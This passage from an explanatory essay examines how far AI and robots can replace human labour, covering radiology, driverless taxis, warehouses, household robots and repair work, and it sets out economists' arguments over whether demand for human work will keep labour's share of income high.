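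A program trained to find one condition may do very well on scans like those it learned from but badly on scans from another hospital. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult scans. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, trainees 45 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 per cent. AI had done well on written case reports, but it did not do as well on these images. Within a few months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51 per cent, more than the trainees.

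Mousa gives other reasons why radiologists would still be needed even if AI read every scan perfectly. Regulators and insurers often require a doctor to take responsibility for the result. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. And when scans become quicker and cheaper to read, doctors order more of them, which can offset the time saved on each one.

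A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how an AI system can decide which cases need more human attention. Two radiologists normally read every scan. Under the AI-supported method, the system gave each scan a risk score, and only those with the highest score went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in about 106,000 women and found that AI-supported screening detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings.

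The system could misjudge some scans and still sort them well enough to show where a second reader would help most. A radiologist still looked at every scan, but the hospitals needed little more than half as many readings for the same number of women. If the volume of screening does not grow to match, radiologists will have less of this work.

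## Robots and driverless cars in unpredictable surroundings

Physical work has been harder to automate than office work, partly because physical mistakes are often harder to correct. A robot that grips a wine glass too hard can break it before anyone can step in, whereas a radiologist can still correctly read a scan that an AI system has misread, because the mistake doesn't change the scan.

Physical objects also vary in ways that paperwork does not. A towel can lie crumpled in countless ways, and its shape changes again when a robot lifts a corner, while two correctly typed copies of an address are identical. A city can't keep its cyclists, roadworks and parked vans in fixed positions the way an office can require customers to fill in a standard form.

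Training data also cost more for robots than for language models. Developers of language models could start with text that people had already written. No comparable record exists of how hard people press when they fold a shirt or turn a tap, so robotics companies have to collect one. They often do this by having someone guide a robot through the movements, which takes at least an hour of the robot's time for each hour of data.

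In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage companies, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines had already taken over many simple, repetitive jobs done by eye and hand. He argued that people kept their greatest advantage in flexible thinking and in flexible use of their senses and hands. They could also use their legs, "on rough terrain as well as smooth", to take those abilities wherever they were needed.

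People's advantage over AI in flexible thinking has shrunk quickly, as the recent results in mathematics and diagnosis show. An AI model can now explain how to unblock most drains, but someone still has to go to the house and do it. Driverless taxis are a harder test of Simon's view, because driving combines eyes, hands and judgement in surroundings that nobody fully controls.

### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

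Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market. In February 2026 its cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars share ordinary streets with other traffic, so most of the progress has come from better machines. But marked lanes, traffic signals and a highway code had already made those streets far more predictable than a field or a kitchen.

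Waymo's remote staff advise the software but do not steer the cars. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of agents, and one trained for that kind of request answers. An agent might check whether a car is empty or clean, or suggest a path round an obstacle. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the software can reject the advice. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

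Aurora's driverless lorries use a similar arrangement. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote specialist to a dispatcher who advises a human driver about problems such as an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the lorry should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a stuck car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour, as a last resort, according to the company's letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry. This can save sending someone to move the car.

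Remote advice can be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Even so, Waymo said in its letter to Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

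### How many cars each agent supports

The exception rate for a driverless car is the number of requests for human help per mile. Markey asked seven companies for this figure, and all of them refused to give it. Waymo told him only that its rate had fallen materially and that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, which limits how much help the agents can be giving.

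| Waymo, February 2026 | Calculated from its figures |
|---|---|
| Cars in the fleet for each agent on duty | About 43 |
| Cars in the fleet for each full-time agent employed | About 10 |
| Miles driven for each hour an agent is on duty | About 340 |
| Agents' time for each ride | About 1.8 minutes |

The first two rows differ so much because the service runs day and night. Filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 70 posts need almost 300 employees. Both rows count the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked, so the number of moving cars per agent is lower.

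Agents' time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests, is a better measure of how much labour the cars save. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles for each ride, counting the miles without a passenger. At an average of 15 miles an hour, a human driver would need 40 minutes to cover that distance, so the remote agents supply less than a twentieth of the labour a driver would.

The number of agents could still grow. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026 and reportedly wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. If the agents' time per car fell by 85 per cent, about 70 would be enough. Waymo told Markey that it expects requests per mile to keep falling quickly and will adjust its staffing to match.

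Some remote jobs exist because of regulation. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars, partly because they worried about taxi drivers losing their jobs. They later relaxed the rule, and by early 2025 the company Pony.ai had one operator for every 20 cars and was aiming for one for every 30.

Remote work also weakens the advantage Simon saw in having legs. A taxi driver has to be in the same city as the passenger, but about half of Waymo's remote agents are in the Philippines. Their pay need not follow American wages, even if their number grows.

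### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to a human agent to confirm that the car can cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion.

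Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some for ordinary reasons such as heavy traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others.

SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, gave a more critical account of the day. It reported at least 63 manual retrievals of Waymo cars and said that the cars had held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. It also said that over 1,500 cars had stalled, but that figure probably counts stops, not cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

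An average ratio of cars to agents is a poor guide to such a day. If all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, and 70 agents had each needed 30 seconds per request, the last car would have waited about six minutes. The Postal Service could leave an image of an envelope unread for that long, but a car waiting at a junction blocks the road.

Waymo could prevent such delays by employing many more agents, but most would have nothing to do on a normal day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the company should have suspended its service sooner. Waymo has since changed its system so that it can mark a whole area as blacked out, which reduces requests from cars there, so a single correction can remove thousands of exceptions.

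### Work at the depot and the roadside

Remote agents are only a small part of the workforce behind the cars. Waymo's letter to Markey also lists mechanics, electricians, security guards and the "service specialists" who get cars ready for passengers. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a contract worker from Waymo's San Francisco depots about cleaning up what passengers leave on the back seat. Reist's outlet is openly hostile to Waymo, but the need for cleaners is plausible regardless, since any taxi company has to clean its cars.

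Other staff go out to cars that cannot return on their own. On 4 July 2026, many Waymo cars stalled and some ran out of charge, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Tow trucks could not reach them for two hours. Simon's forecast has been more accurate for this work than for driving, because someone has to reach the car, see what is wrong and use their hands.

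Depot work looks easier to automate than roadside work. The same few models of car return to the same bays every night, so a company could design a cleaning or charging machine around them. Roadside problems, such as a car stuck on a hill between two delivery vans, are different each time.

Pony.ai's accounts suggest that all this labour costs less than the cars earn. 刘 (2026), in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？*, reports that the company's cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now make a profit individually. The calculation includes pay for remote and ground staff, cleaning, repairs, charging, insurance, parking, data and depreciation, which makes up about half the total. Paying people therefore accounts for less than half the cost of running a car.

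Pony.ai as a whole still loses money. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent 403 million yuan on research and development, more than its revenue of 299 million. In terms of the adaptation rule, each car saves money, but the 2,768 cars Pony.ai had at the end of September are not yet enough to repay the cost of developing the system. The same software can drive many more cars, so the company has a strong reason to expand.

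### Warehouse picking

Amazon's earlier robots left the picking of items to people. In May 2025 the company introduced Vulcan, a robot arm with a sense of touch, which can take an item from a crowded compartment or push others aside to make room for a new one. Amazon said that Vulcan could handle about 75 per cent of the types of item in its warehouses at a speed comparable to its workers'. It passes the rest to a person.

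The share of work left to people could be more or less than a quarter, depending on how often customers order the awkward items. A warehouse keeps a record of every product, so it can assign a person to the ones that robots tend to drop, which is an advantage over an office whose AI system makes random mistakes.

A warehouse robot can save money even if it can't pick every item. Suppose a worker costs $25 an hour and picks 250 items in that time, or 10 cents an item, while a robot costs 4 cents an item. If the robot picks three-quarters of the items and people pick the rest, the average cost is 5.5 cents an item. The warehouse then needs only a quarter as many pickers for the same number of orders.

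Vulcan needed better machinery, because earlier arms could not measure how hard they were pressing. But it also depends on orderly surroundings. The shelves come to a fixed station, the compartments are similar in design, and the computer has a record of what should be in each one.

### Household robots

A household robot has to work in uncontrolled surroundings. Families own different furniture, leave things on the floor and expect a robot not to break their belongings. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, at $20,000 or $499 a month. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the customer can let a 1X employee operate it remotely.

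Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, and a person controlled everything she saw it do. The robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. At $30 an hour, its monthly fee would pay a human cleaner for more than 16 hours.

A remotely operated robot doesn't save labour if the operator takes as long as a cleaner would. But 1X can use the recordings as training data, so the operators may be helping to automate their own jobs. Until then, remote operation could let someone in a low-wage country clean a house in London. A human would still do the work, but local cleaners would face much more competition.

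Tests without a remote operator suggest that robots can learn to cope with unfamiliar homes. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American company, had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. The robots did better as the number of homes in the training data rose. Robots trained on data from about 100 homes did roughly as well as robots that had trained in the test homes.

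Nobody had rearranged these homes to suit the robots, so the improvement came from the training. The result also suggests that a company doesn't have to pay for adaptations in every new home. The robots still made mistakes, though, and mistakes matter less when tidying than when carrying soup.

### Sewing clothes

Inventors mechanised stitching in the nineteenth century, but factories still needed a person at each sewing machine to guide the cloth. Cloth stretches, slips and folds, and two pieces of different shapes often have to meet along a curved seam, so the person sewing constantly makes small corrections by hand.

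In 2016 the American inventor Jonathan Zornow got round the problem by stiffening cloth with a water-soluble plastic, so that an ordinary industrial robot could handle it like a thin board. The robot sewed the pieces into a T-shirt, and a wash removed the plastic. This was standardisation, because the robot never had to handle limp cloth. The method does not suit materials that water would damage.

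Another American company, SoftWear Automation, used cameras to track the cloth as it moved. In 2017 the Chinese manufacturer Tianyuan Garments planned to make T-shirts in Arkansas on SoftWear's machines. Its chairman predicted a labour cost of about 33 cents a shirt and said that even the cheapest labour market could not compete. T-shirts are among the simplest garments, however, and people continued to sew most of the world's clothes.

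Low wages probably explain part of the delay, as they did for the hand-loom weavers of Ulster. Changing fashions also explain some of it, because a worker who has sewn one style of blouse can soon learn the next, while a factory may have to adapt its machines again for a style it makes for only a few weeks. Robots that could learn a new style from a demonstration would cost less to adapt, which would remove much of the workers' advantage.

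### Repair and building

Part of a repair is finding out what needs fixing. A plumber called to a damp ceiling doesn't know whether the water is from a pipe, a shower or the roof. The house may contain fittings from several decades, some badly installed by a previous owner. To reach the leak, the plumber may have to climb into a loft, lift a floorboard and avoid an electric cable.

Handing failures over to a person is also more expensive than in an office. When a computer could not read an address, a keyer hundreds of miles away could finish the job in seconds. If a repair robot gets stuck under a floor and nobody can free it remotely, a plumber has to travel to the house.

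Suppose a plumber's visit costs $150, a robot's visit costs $60 and each repair has ten steps. If the robot succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it finishes only 35 per cent of repairs, and a plumber has to complete the rest at the full $150. The average repair costs about $158, so the robot is not worth sending. At 95 per cent a step, it finishes 60 per cent of repairs and the average cost falls to about $120. A small improvement in reliability could therefore take away much of the plumber's work, provided the robot's failures did no damage.

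Manufacturers can also reduce the need for skilled repair. If a boiler's electronics are on a single board, a technician can replace the board without tracing the fault. If a new appliance costs less than an hour of a technician's time, many owners won't have the old one repaired.

Building sites pose another difficulty because the work itself changes the surroundings. A corridor that was clear on Monday may have a ladder, wet plaster and a new wall in it by Wednesday. Builders have used machines mostly for narrow, repetitive tasks. The bricklaying robot SAM could lay bricks along a straight wall, but masons still had to tidy the mortar and build the corners.

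The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson calculated in 2023 that value added per American construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Many things besides automation affect that figure, including regulation and how statisticians measure the quality of buildings. But such a fall would be unlikely if machines had replaced much of the labour.

Builders can avoid the unpredictable site by making parts of a house in a factory. The American company Katerra raised around $2 billion to do this on a large scale and went bankrupt in 2021. The company also had financial and management problems, so its failure does not prove that the method cannot work. But a housing factory needs steady orders for similar buildings, and buildings differ because of their sites, local rules and customers' wishes.

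AI could lower the pay for repairs before robots can do them. If a householder can point a phone at a leaking boiler and learn which part has failed, someone with much less training than a heating engineer might be able to replace it. More people would then do this work for lower wages, as happened with taxi driving.

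## Economic theory of a preference for human work

Few people with a leaking boiler would pay extra for a person to fix it. If robots learned to repair boilers cheaply, they would take the plumber's work. Economists who expect human labour to stay valuable after broad automation therefore rely mostly on buyers wanting a person for some things. They have to explain why buyers would spend much of their income on human work when machines offered so much else.

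### From cheap goods to human services

Imas defines commodities as products whose value does not depend on who made them. If AI makes commodities much cheaper, people become richer because the same pay buys more. Imas expects them to spend much of what they save in the relational sector.

Imas draws an analogy with the history of farming. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on factory goods and later on services. Farming became a smaller part of the economy even as it produced more food. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain the rest.

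The argument depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by one per cent. If a household spends a tenth of its budget on human services, with an income elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold increase in its budget raises that spending about 32-fold, to 32 per cent of the budget. The elasticity cannot stay at 1.5 for ever, because the household would be spending its entire budget on human services once the budget had grown a hundredfold. A high elasticity today therefore implies that the share spent on human services is rising with income, but it cannot be used to predict how large that share will eventually become.

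Imas also points to Baumol's cost disease, in which a service that is hard to automate becomes more expensive relative to goods that machines make ever more cheaply. If people keep buying the service, it takes a growing share of their spending. Governments usually treat this as a problem because it makes schools and hospitals expensive, but Imas welcomes it because much of the extra spending goes to workers' pay.

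Imas grants that none of this has to keep the labour share up. Suppose the relational sector grows from a fifth of all spending to two-fifths and pays half its revenue to workers, while machines do everything else. The labour share would then be 20 per cent, less than half what it is in American business today. Imas's prediction about where people would work could be right even if labour lost most of its share.

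Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) study a competitive economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output. They prove that wages are highest at one labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation raises wages while labour's share is above that level, but lowers them if it pushes the share below it.

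Imas also limits his claim to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for more human services. He is more worried about poorer countries that have built their economies on making commodities for rich ones.

### Wanting what others cannot have

Imas draws on the French thinker René Girard to explain why people would not eventually have enough human service, as they do food. Girard argued that people want things partly because other people want them, and Imas adds that they want a thing even more when others cannot have it. This desire depends on comparison with other people, so no level of income satisfies it for everyone.

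Machine-made goods satisfy this desire poorly if anyone can order another copy. Imas argues that buyers see a person's work as limited in supply and AI's work as endlessly reproducible, and his experiments with art prints support this view.

Exclusivity explains the demand for a famous painter better than the demand for a nurse. Patients want a kind and attentive nurse, but they do not usually value that care more because other patients lack it. Imas counts both painting and nursing as relational work, and he also believes that people value empathy and connection for their own sake. But those desires may be easier to satisfy than the desire for exclusivity, because someone who already has one devoted nurse gains little from a tenth.

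The desire for exclusivity, which is the hardest to satisfy, may therefore support the fewest jobs. Buyers who want it compete for particular people, such as the most admired tailor or singer, and could bid up those people's pay enormously without hiring anyone else. Care, teaching and hospitality employ far more people, but Imas has less reason to think that demand for these services would keep growing faster than income.

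### How a weak preference could be enough

Although Trammell doubts that labour's share will stay high, his Forethought essay contains the clearest argument that it could. Trammell describes a consumer's satisfaction, u, with a formula:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human work, and e is a constant of about 2.7. Satisfaction from each quantity rises quickly at first and then levels off, approaching 10 points for machine-made goods and 1 point for human work. The first unit of human work is worth a tenth as much as the first unit of machine-made goods, so this consumer has a mild taste for human work and could live well without it.

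Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit would add. One more unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^(−K) points, and one more unit of human work adds e^(−L). Multiplying each by its quantity gives the amount people spend on it, so labour's share is

Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K)).

Trammell keeps L fixed, because the number of machines can grow without limit but each person can supply only one person's work. With L at 1, the formula gives these results:

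| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human work | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

When K is 10, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them. They spend 99 per cent of their money on human work, although it provides only about 6 per cent of their satisfaction. Water is cheap for the same reason, since people need it to live but usually have enough that another litre is worth little to them.

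Labour's share rises in this model whenever doubling the quantity of machine-made goods more than halves the value of an additional unit. Computing has followed this pattern. In a 2026 discussion with Imas and Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that the world's stock of transistors had grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing had fallen. Trammell offered a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months.

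Trammell thinks that standard economic models are biased against this possibility. Many combine all products into a single quantity called output, which people can consume or turn into new machines. In such a model, labour keeps a high share of income only if machines cannot be built without it. If machines can build machines but people still want human singers, a model has to treat machines and songs as separate products to show what happens to the singers' pay.

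### Other things that stay scarce

Human work is one of several things that machines cannot multiply. Trammell lists others: natural beaches, historical artefacts, raw materials, cleared flight paths for private jets, and products protected by a patent. Rich consumers might spend their money on these instead, and most of it would then go to owners rather than workers.

Neither these nor human performance dominates the economy today. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent, and pay in that sector is less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. This comparison favours Trammell's argument because performers are only a small part of what Imas means by relational work.

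Goods that people use to compete can become plentiful without losing their value. If two rival armies each double their stock of drones, neither is closer to winning, and both may want more drones as much as before. Trammell applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, marketing and lawsuits. If doubling the supply of such a good halves its price, its share of spending stays the same. Its share could grow if, for example, the army with the most equipment always won. But if extra legal work stopped affecting verdicts, people would spend a falling share of their income on legal work.

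Some people may also never have enough of certain things. Trammell's example is a utilitarian who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible and could use machines to create happy artificial minds. Others might want to extend their own lives indefinitely. Suppose everyone had a use for machine-made goods that was worth half a point per unit, however many units they already had. With K at 10, labour's share would be 7 per cent instead of 99 per cent, and it would keep falling as K grew.

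This result depends on how many people have such a desire and how rich they are. Most people do not spend their money creating happy minds, and their other wants may well level off. But Trammell's result can hold even if only a few people have such a desire, provided they end up owning most of the wealth.

### Customers' time

A free service still takes the customer's time. Trammell notes that people already spend much more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more. If machines offered far better entertainment than either, people might not want to spend an evening at a play, even a free one.

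He illustrates this with a second formula:

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^(−K)) + L.

L is now the fraction of a customer's time spent on a human service, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative. A full evening with a human performer is worth 1 point. If an evening of machine-made entertainment is worth 0.8, the customer chooses the performer. If it improves to 1.2, the customer spends no time with the performer, even if the performance is free. Real people like variety, so they would probably still go to an occasional concert, but the formula shows how a service could lose customers without getting worse or more expensive.

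Other limits work the same way. A person can eat only so many meals, so every dinner cooked by a human chef replaces one that a machine might have made tastier and healthier. A handmade chair takes up room that a more comfortable machine-made chair could use. Adding a trace of human work to a machine-made product could get round these limits, but Trammell doubts people would pay much for a jumper with a single human stitch.

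Time also limits how many people could work in personal services. Suppose every adult worked 30 hours a week providing one-to-one services that the customer has to attend, such as massage or private tuition. The average adult would then have to spend 30 hours a week as a customer. That is possible if nobody has any other job, but it would leave less time for family, sleep and enjoying what machines produce. If a few owners had most of the income, they could not attend enough sessions to employ everyone else.

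Some work avoids this problem because most of it is done without the customer present. A Savile Row customer, for example, has to attend only the fittings. Trammell concedes a similar point about musicians, since an hour's concert can draw on years of songwriting and practice. The objection therefore applies more strongly to companionship and live service than to crafts and composition.

### New products

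The idea that people will run out of uses for machine-made goods assumes that the goods stay much the same. Trammell thinks an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have made the same mistake. In this example, horses, cheese and yurts stand in for machine-made goods. Anyone with enough of them would rather hear a song than own another horse, so the economist might have predicted that, as people became richer, they would eventually spend nearly all their money on singers.

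A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on singers as a share of the economy. Trammell's main explanation is that inventors kept creating things, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses could replace. He puts this into a third formula:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

N is now the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide with the products available at the time. Inventing new kinds of product raises N. The results with L still fixed at 1 depend heavily on how fast it rises:

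| Machine-made goods (K) | Most they can offer (N) | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 30 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

If machines make ten times as much of the same products, labour's share rises from 9 to 99 per cent. If new products also raise N tenfold, the share falls to 1 per cent instead. In this example, N has to rise only about threefold to keep labour's share from growing.

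In the last row, an hour of human work buys the same quantity of machine-made goods as in the first row, but total income measured in those goods is about nine times larger, and nearly all of the increase goes to the machines' owners. The model cannot be used to predict unemployment because it fixes the amount of human work.

Rental prices for AI chips show how new uses can restore the value of something plentiful. Patel observed that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although newer chips were better and there were many more of them. AI models had improved, so users could do more valuable things with each chip.

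Trammell also compares human work to Coca-Cola. In 1940 the original drink had over half of American soda sales by value, and it now has less than a fifth. Its share fell even though Americans now buy far more soda and only one company can make Coke, because other companies kept inventing new drinks and customers spent their money on those. If the only alternative had been more and more 7Up, people might have paid a great deal for a Coke.

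The comparison with Coke is imperfect, because a rival can imitate its taste but no machine can be human. Trammell accepts that people may always prefer to watch human footballers, however much anyone spends on developing robots with appealing personalities. But people could still spend less on football if there were a new product they would rather buy, even one that did not imitate football.

People could invent new human services as well. Trammell expects new machine-made products to outpace them, because the human body and mind limit what a human service can be, while machines could take almost any form. He is probably right that machine-made products could be more varied, but people might not value the extra variety much. After a thousand new kinds of entertainment, the next one might add very little. Trammell's conclusion depends on inventions continuing to raise N a long way.

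### Competing for status

In *A world without work?* (2025), the economist Vincenzo Alfano and the philosopher Pietro Maffettone apply the status argument to an extreme case, in which everyone has a machine that makes any product for free. A pair of €870 Prada trainers would no longer impress anyone, because anyone could have a perfect copy. People who wanted to show their status would turn to things that took human time, which would still be scarce.

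People would also need a reason to supply their time to others. Free goods would be useless as wages, so Alfano and Maffettone expect people to work for claims on other people's time. Markets and money would survive, and so would inequality, because customers would want some people's time more than others'. They admit that the argument fails if the machine that makes goods free can also copy human beings.

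Trammell first answers that other things would compete with human time as marks of status. Alfano and Maffettone themselves mention Van Gogh's paintings, whose supply is fixed no matter how rich people become. A collector who outbids others for one does not create a job for a living painter.

His other answer is that people can compete by owning things instead of by spending. Rich people already buy sports teams, racehorses and newspapers partly for prestige, and some compete simply to have the largest fortune. Those who compete by investing will tend to grow richer than those who spend their money on attendants, so the investors' tastes will shape a growing share of what the economy produces.

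People may also compete for status without paying each other. Collier, in *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, describes courtiers at Versailles who spent their days on gossip, ceremony and disputes over who could wear which hat in front of a duke. She also discusses a 1984 study of upper-class women in an American city, nearly all of whom sat on charity boards instead of having a paid job. Some doubted that their work achieved much, but it kept them in the right social circle.

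Versailles also held feasts with hundreds of costumed servants, so the courtiers' rivalry did create work for other people. But the examples weaken the inference that people who want status will hire workers. In a society where nobody needed a job, people might judge each other mainly by whom they knew.

### What today's rich can tell us

In the comments below Imas's essay, Imas and Trammell debated whether rich people's spending today shows how everyone will spend in future. Imas points out that the rich can afford almost any machine-made product, yet they still buy handmade clothes, original art and meals prepared by private cooks. He sees no reason why other people would not do the same once they became as rich.

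Trammell replied that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people then, but they still spend almost nothing on human performers. He thinks today's middle class may spend a smaller share of its income on human-intrinsic goods than the medieval rich did, because it can buy things that no medieval lord could.

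His first formula illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the average person has 5 units of machine-made goods and spends 52 per cent of their budget on human work. At the same prices, someone with ten times the average budget would spend about 81 per cent of it on human work, and someone with less than 38 per cent of the average budget would spend nothing on human work. An observer might conclude from these differences that everyone would spend more on human work as they grew richer.

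Now suppose machines make ten times as much, and new products raise the most that machines can offer from 10 points to 100. The average person then spends only about 10 per cent of their budget on human work. The observer was right that the rich spent more on human work, but the products available had changed by the time everyone else became rich.

The rich are also an unreliable guide because they can buy so much human work only when most people are much poorer. The rich person in this example buys the work of about 16 people, and a whole society cannot have 16 workers for each customer. If everyone became rich, the price of human work might rise, but the average person could never have as much of it as today's rich do.

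Imas objected that medieval lords, unlike rich people now, could not choose between human and machine work. A lord who wanted a shirt had to employ someone to make it, whereas a billionaire can choose between a tailor and a factory. This is a good reply for clothes and furniture, but a weaker one for cooks, nannies and personal trainers, because nobody yet sells a robot that does those jobs equally well.

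The two economists also measure different things. Imas said that performers were a misleading example, because he was thinking of education, care, therapy and hospitality. He expects people in these jobs to keep the part that customers value most while AI takes over the other tasks. A doctor, for example, might stop filling in insurance forms and spend the time explaining a diagnosis and comforting the patient.

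Trammell accepts that if medicine and similar services are partly relational, their share of spending may have risen a lot over time, unlike performers' share. Imas notes that these sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans. But that figure includes everyone whose job machines cannot yet do, so it does not show how many of these workers customers would still want after broad automation. If doctors only comforted patients, they might spend only a few minutes with each one, and health services could need far fewer doctors.

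Imas eventually agreed that he had overstated the difference between their questions. They still disagree about whether demand for the human part of services is strong enough to outweigh the pull of new products.

### Machines and investors as customers

The argument so far has concerned what people buy to enjoy, but much of an economy's income pays for investment, such as factories and data centres. A company building a data centre has no reason to prefer human builders if robots are cheaper. Patel describes the result as a closed loop, in which machines make more machines and none of the spending goes to people. People would still spend part of their own money on what the machines made.

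If machines built all the new machines, the labour share would equal the share of income that people consume multiplied by the share of that consumption they spend on human work. If people consume 80 per cent of income and spend half of that on human work, the labour share is 40 per cent. If they consume only 20 per cent and invest the rest, the labour share falls to 10 per cent, even though they like human services as much as before.

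In the past, investment did not have this effect, because it also employed people. A Victorian who put his profits into a new mill paid bricklayers and engineers. After broad automation, only an investor's consumption would need human workers.

Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which uses its profits to build data centres. Trammell adds that people who invest most of their wealth like this will own more of the economy over time. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, but one spends more, so its fortune grows by 2 per cent a year while the other's grows by 5 per cent. After a century, the family that saves more has about 95 per cent of their combined wealth, and its preferences largely decide what the two families buy.

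Imas replied that few people want wealth purely for its own sake. He said rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and many of them built libraries or bought expensive things. He also expects investment to become less profitable if people have enough machine-made goods, which would encourage owners to spend more. But he agreed that Patel's conclusion would follow for anyone who only wanted to accumulate wealth.

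No family of savers has taken over the world economy, which gives Imas's view some support. Trammell attributes this to great fortunes passing to heirs who waste them or to foundations that give them away. If people lived much longer, or if trusts could keep reinvesting without interference, fortunes might stop being dispersed in these ways. Taxes could also interrupt their growth, so the outcome depends partly on politics.

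Rapid growth in the number of machines does not prove that Patel is right. Trammell pointed out that if each robot could build 100 more in a year, the price of a robot might fall faster than the number of robots rose. The robots would then be worth less in total, and ballerinas could receive a larger share of income even though their number had not changed. The outcome depends on whether anyone still places a high value on the next robot.

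AI systems might one day own property and decide how to spend their income. Imas sees no reason they would prefer to deal with humans.

### What would prove each side wrong

Imas wants researchers to ask customers how much they would pay for a service that machines perform entirely, and how much for the same service with one task left to a person. The difference would be a human premium. His theory holds only if this premium exists in many ordinary services and richer people spend a larger share of their income on the human versions.

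Imas's argument would be much weaker if customers abandoned human teachers, therapists and carers as soon as machines were equally good and cheaper, or if people who had grown up with AI did not pay more for human work. Imas suspects that evolution would preserve the preference, since people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. But evolution takes many generations, and habits can change within a few years, as they did when shoppers got used to self-checkouts.

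Trammell's theory holds only if machines keep producing things that people want more than another hour of human service. It would be weakened if AI invented thousands of new products and people tried them, lost interest and went back to spending their money on human services, or if the richest owners cut back their investments to buy more of those services.

The labour share itself would be a less decisive test. Trammell's forecast concerns the long run, so a share of 25 per cent a few decades after broad automation would not refute it if the share was still falling. He would find it much harder to explain a share that settled at 25 per cent while machine output grew a thousandfold. Imas has not said how large a share would count as substantial, which makes his forecast harder to test.

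Trammell also says that most of his worries about inequality would remain if the labour share levelled off below 5 per cent, or if a few highly paid entertainers kept it up. Either outcome would contradict his prediction that the share approaches zero, but neither would help ordinary workers much.

Current figures for the whole economy cannot show whether a preference for human work will keep labour valuable, because people still help to make everything that machines produce. According to Trammell, only about half of the income from American computers and electronics goes to capital once the whole supply chain is included. The first test will come when machines can make a product from the raw materials onwards without human work.

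## Case histories of crafts and personal services

For decades, machines have been able to do the basic job of a watchmaker, a bar pianist or a travel agent, yet people still earn a living from all three. Ozimek, in the Economic Innovation Group essay, cites jobs like these as grounds for optimism about AI. He argues that employers could have automated them long ago, and that they survive because customers want the human touch. The strength of this argument depends on how many people did the work before machines could do it, how many do it now, what they earn, and whether customers were paying specifically for a human worker.

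### Swiss watches after quartz

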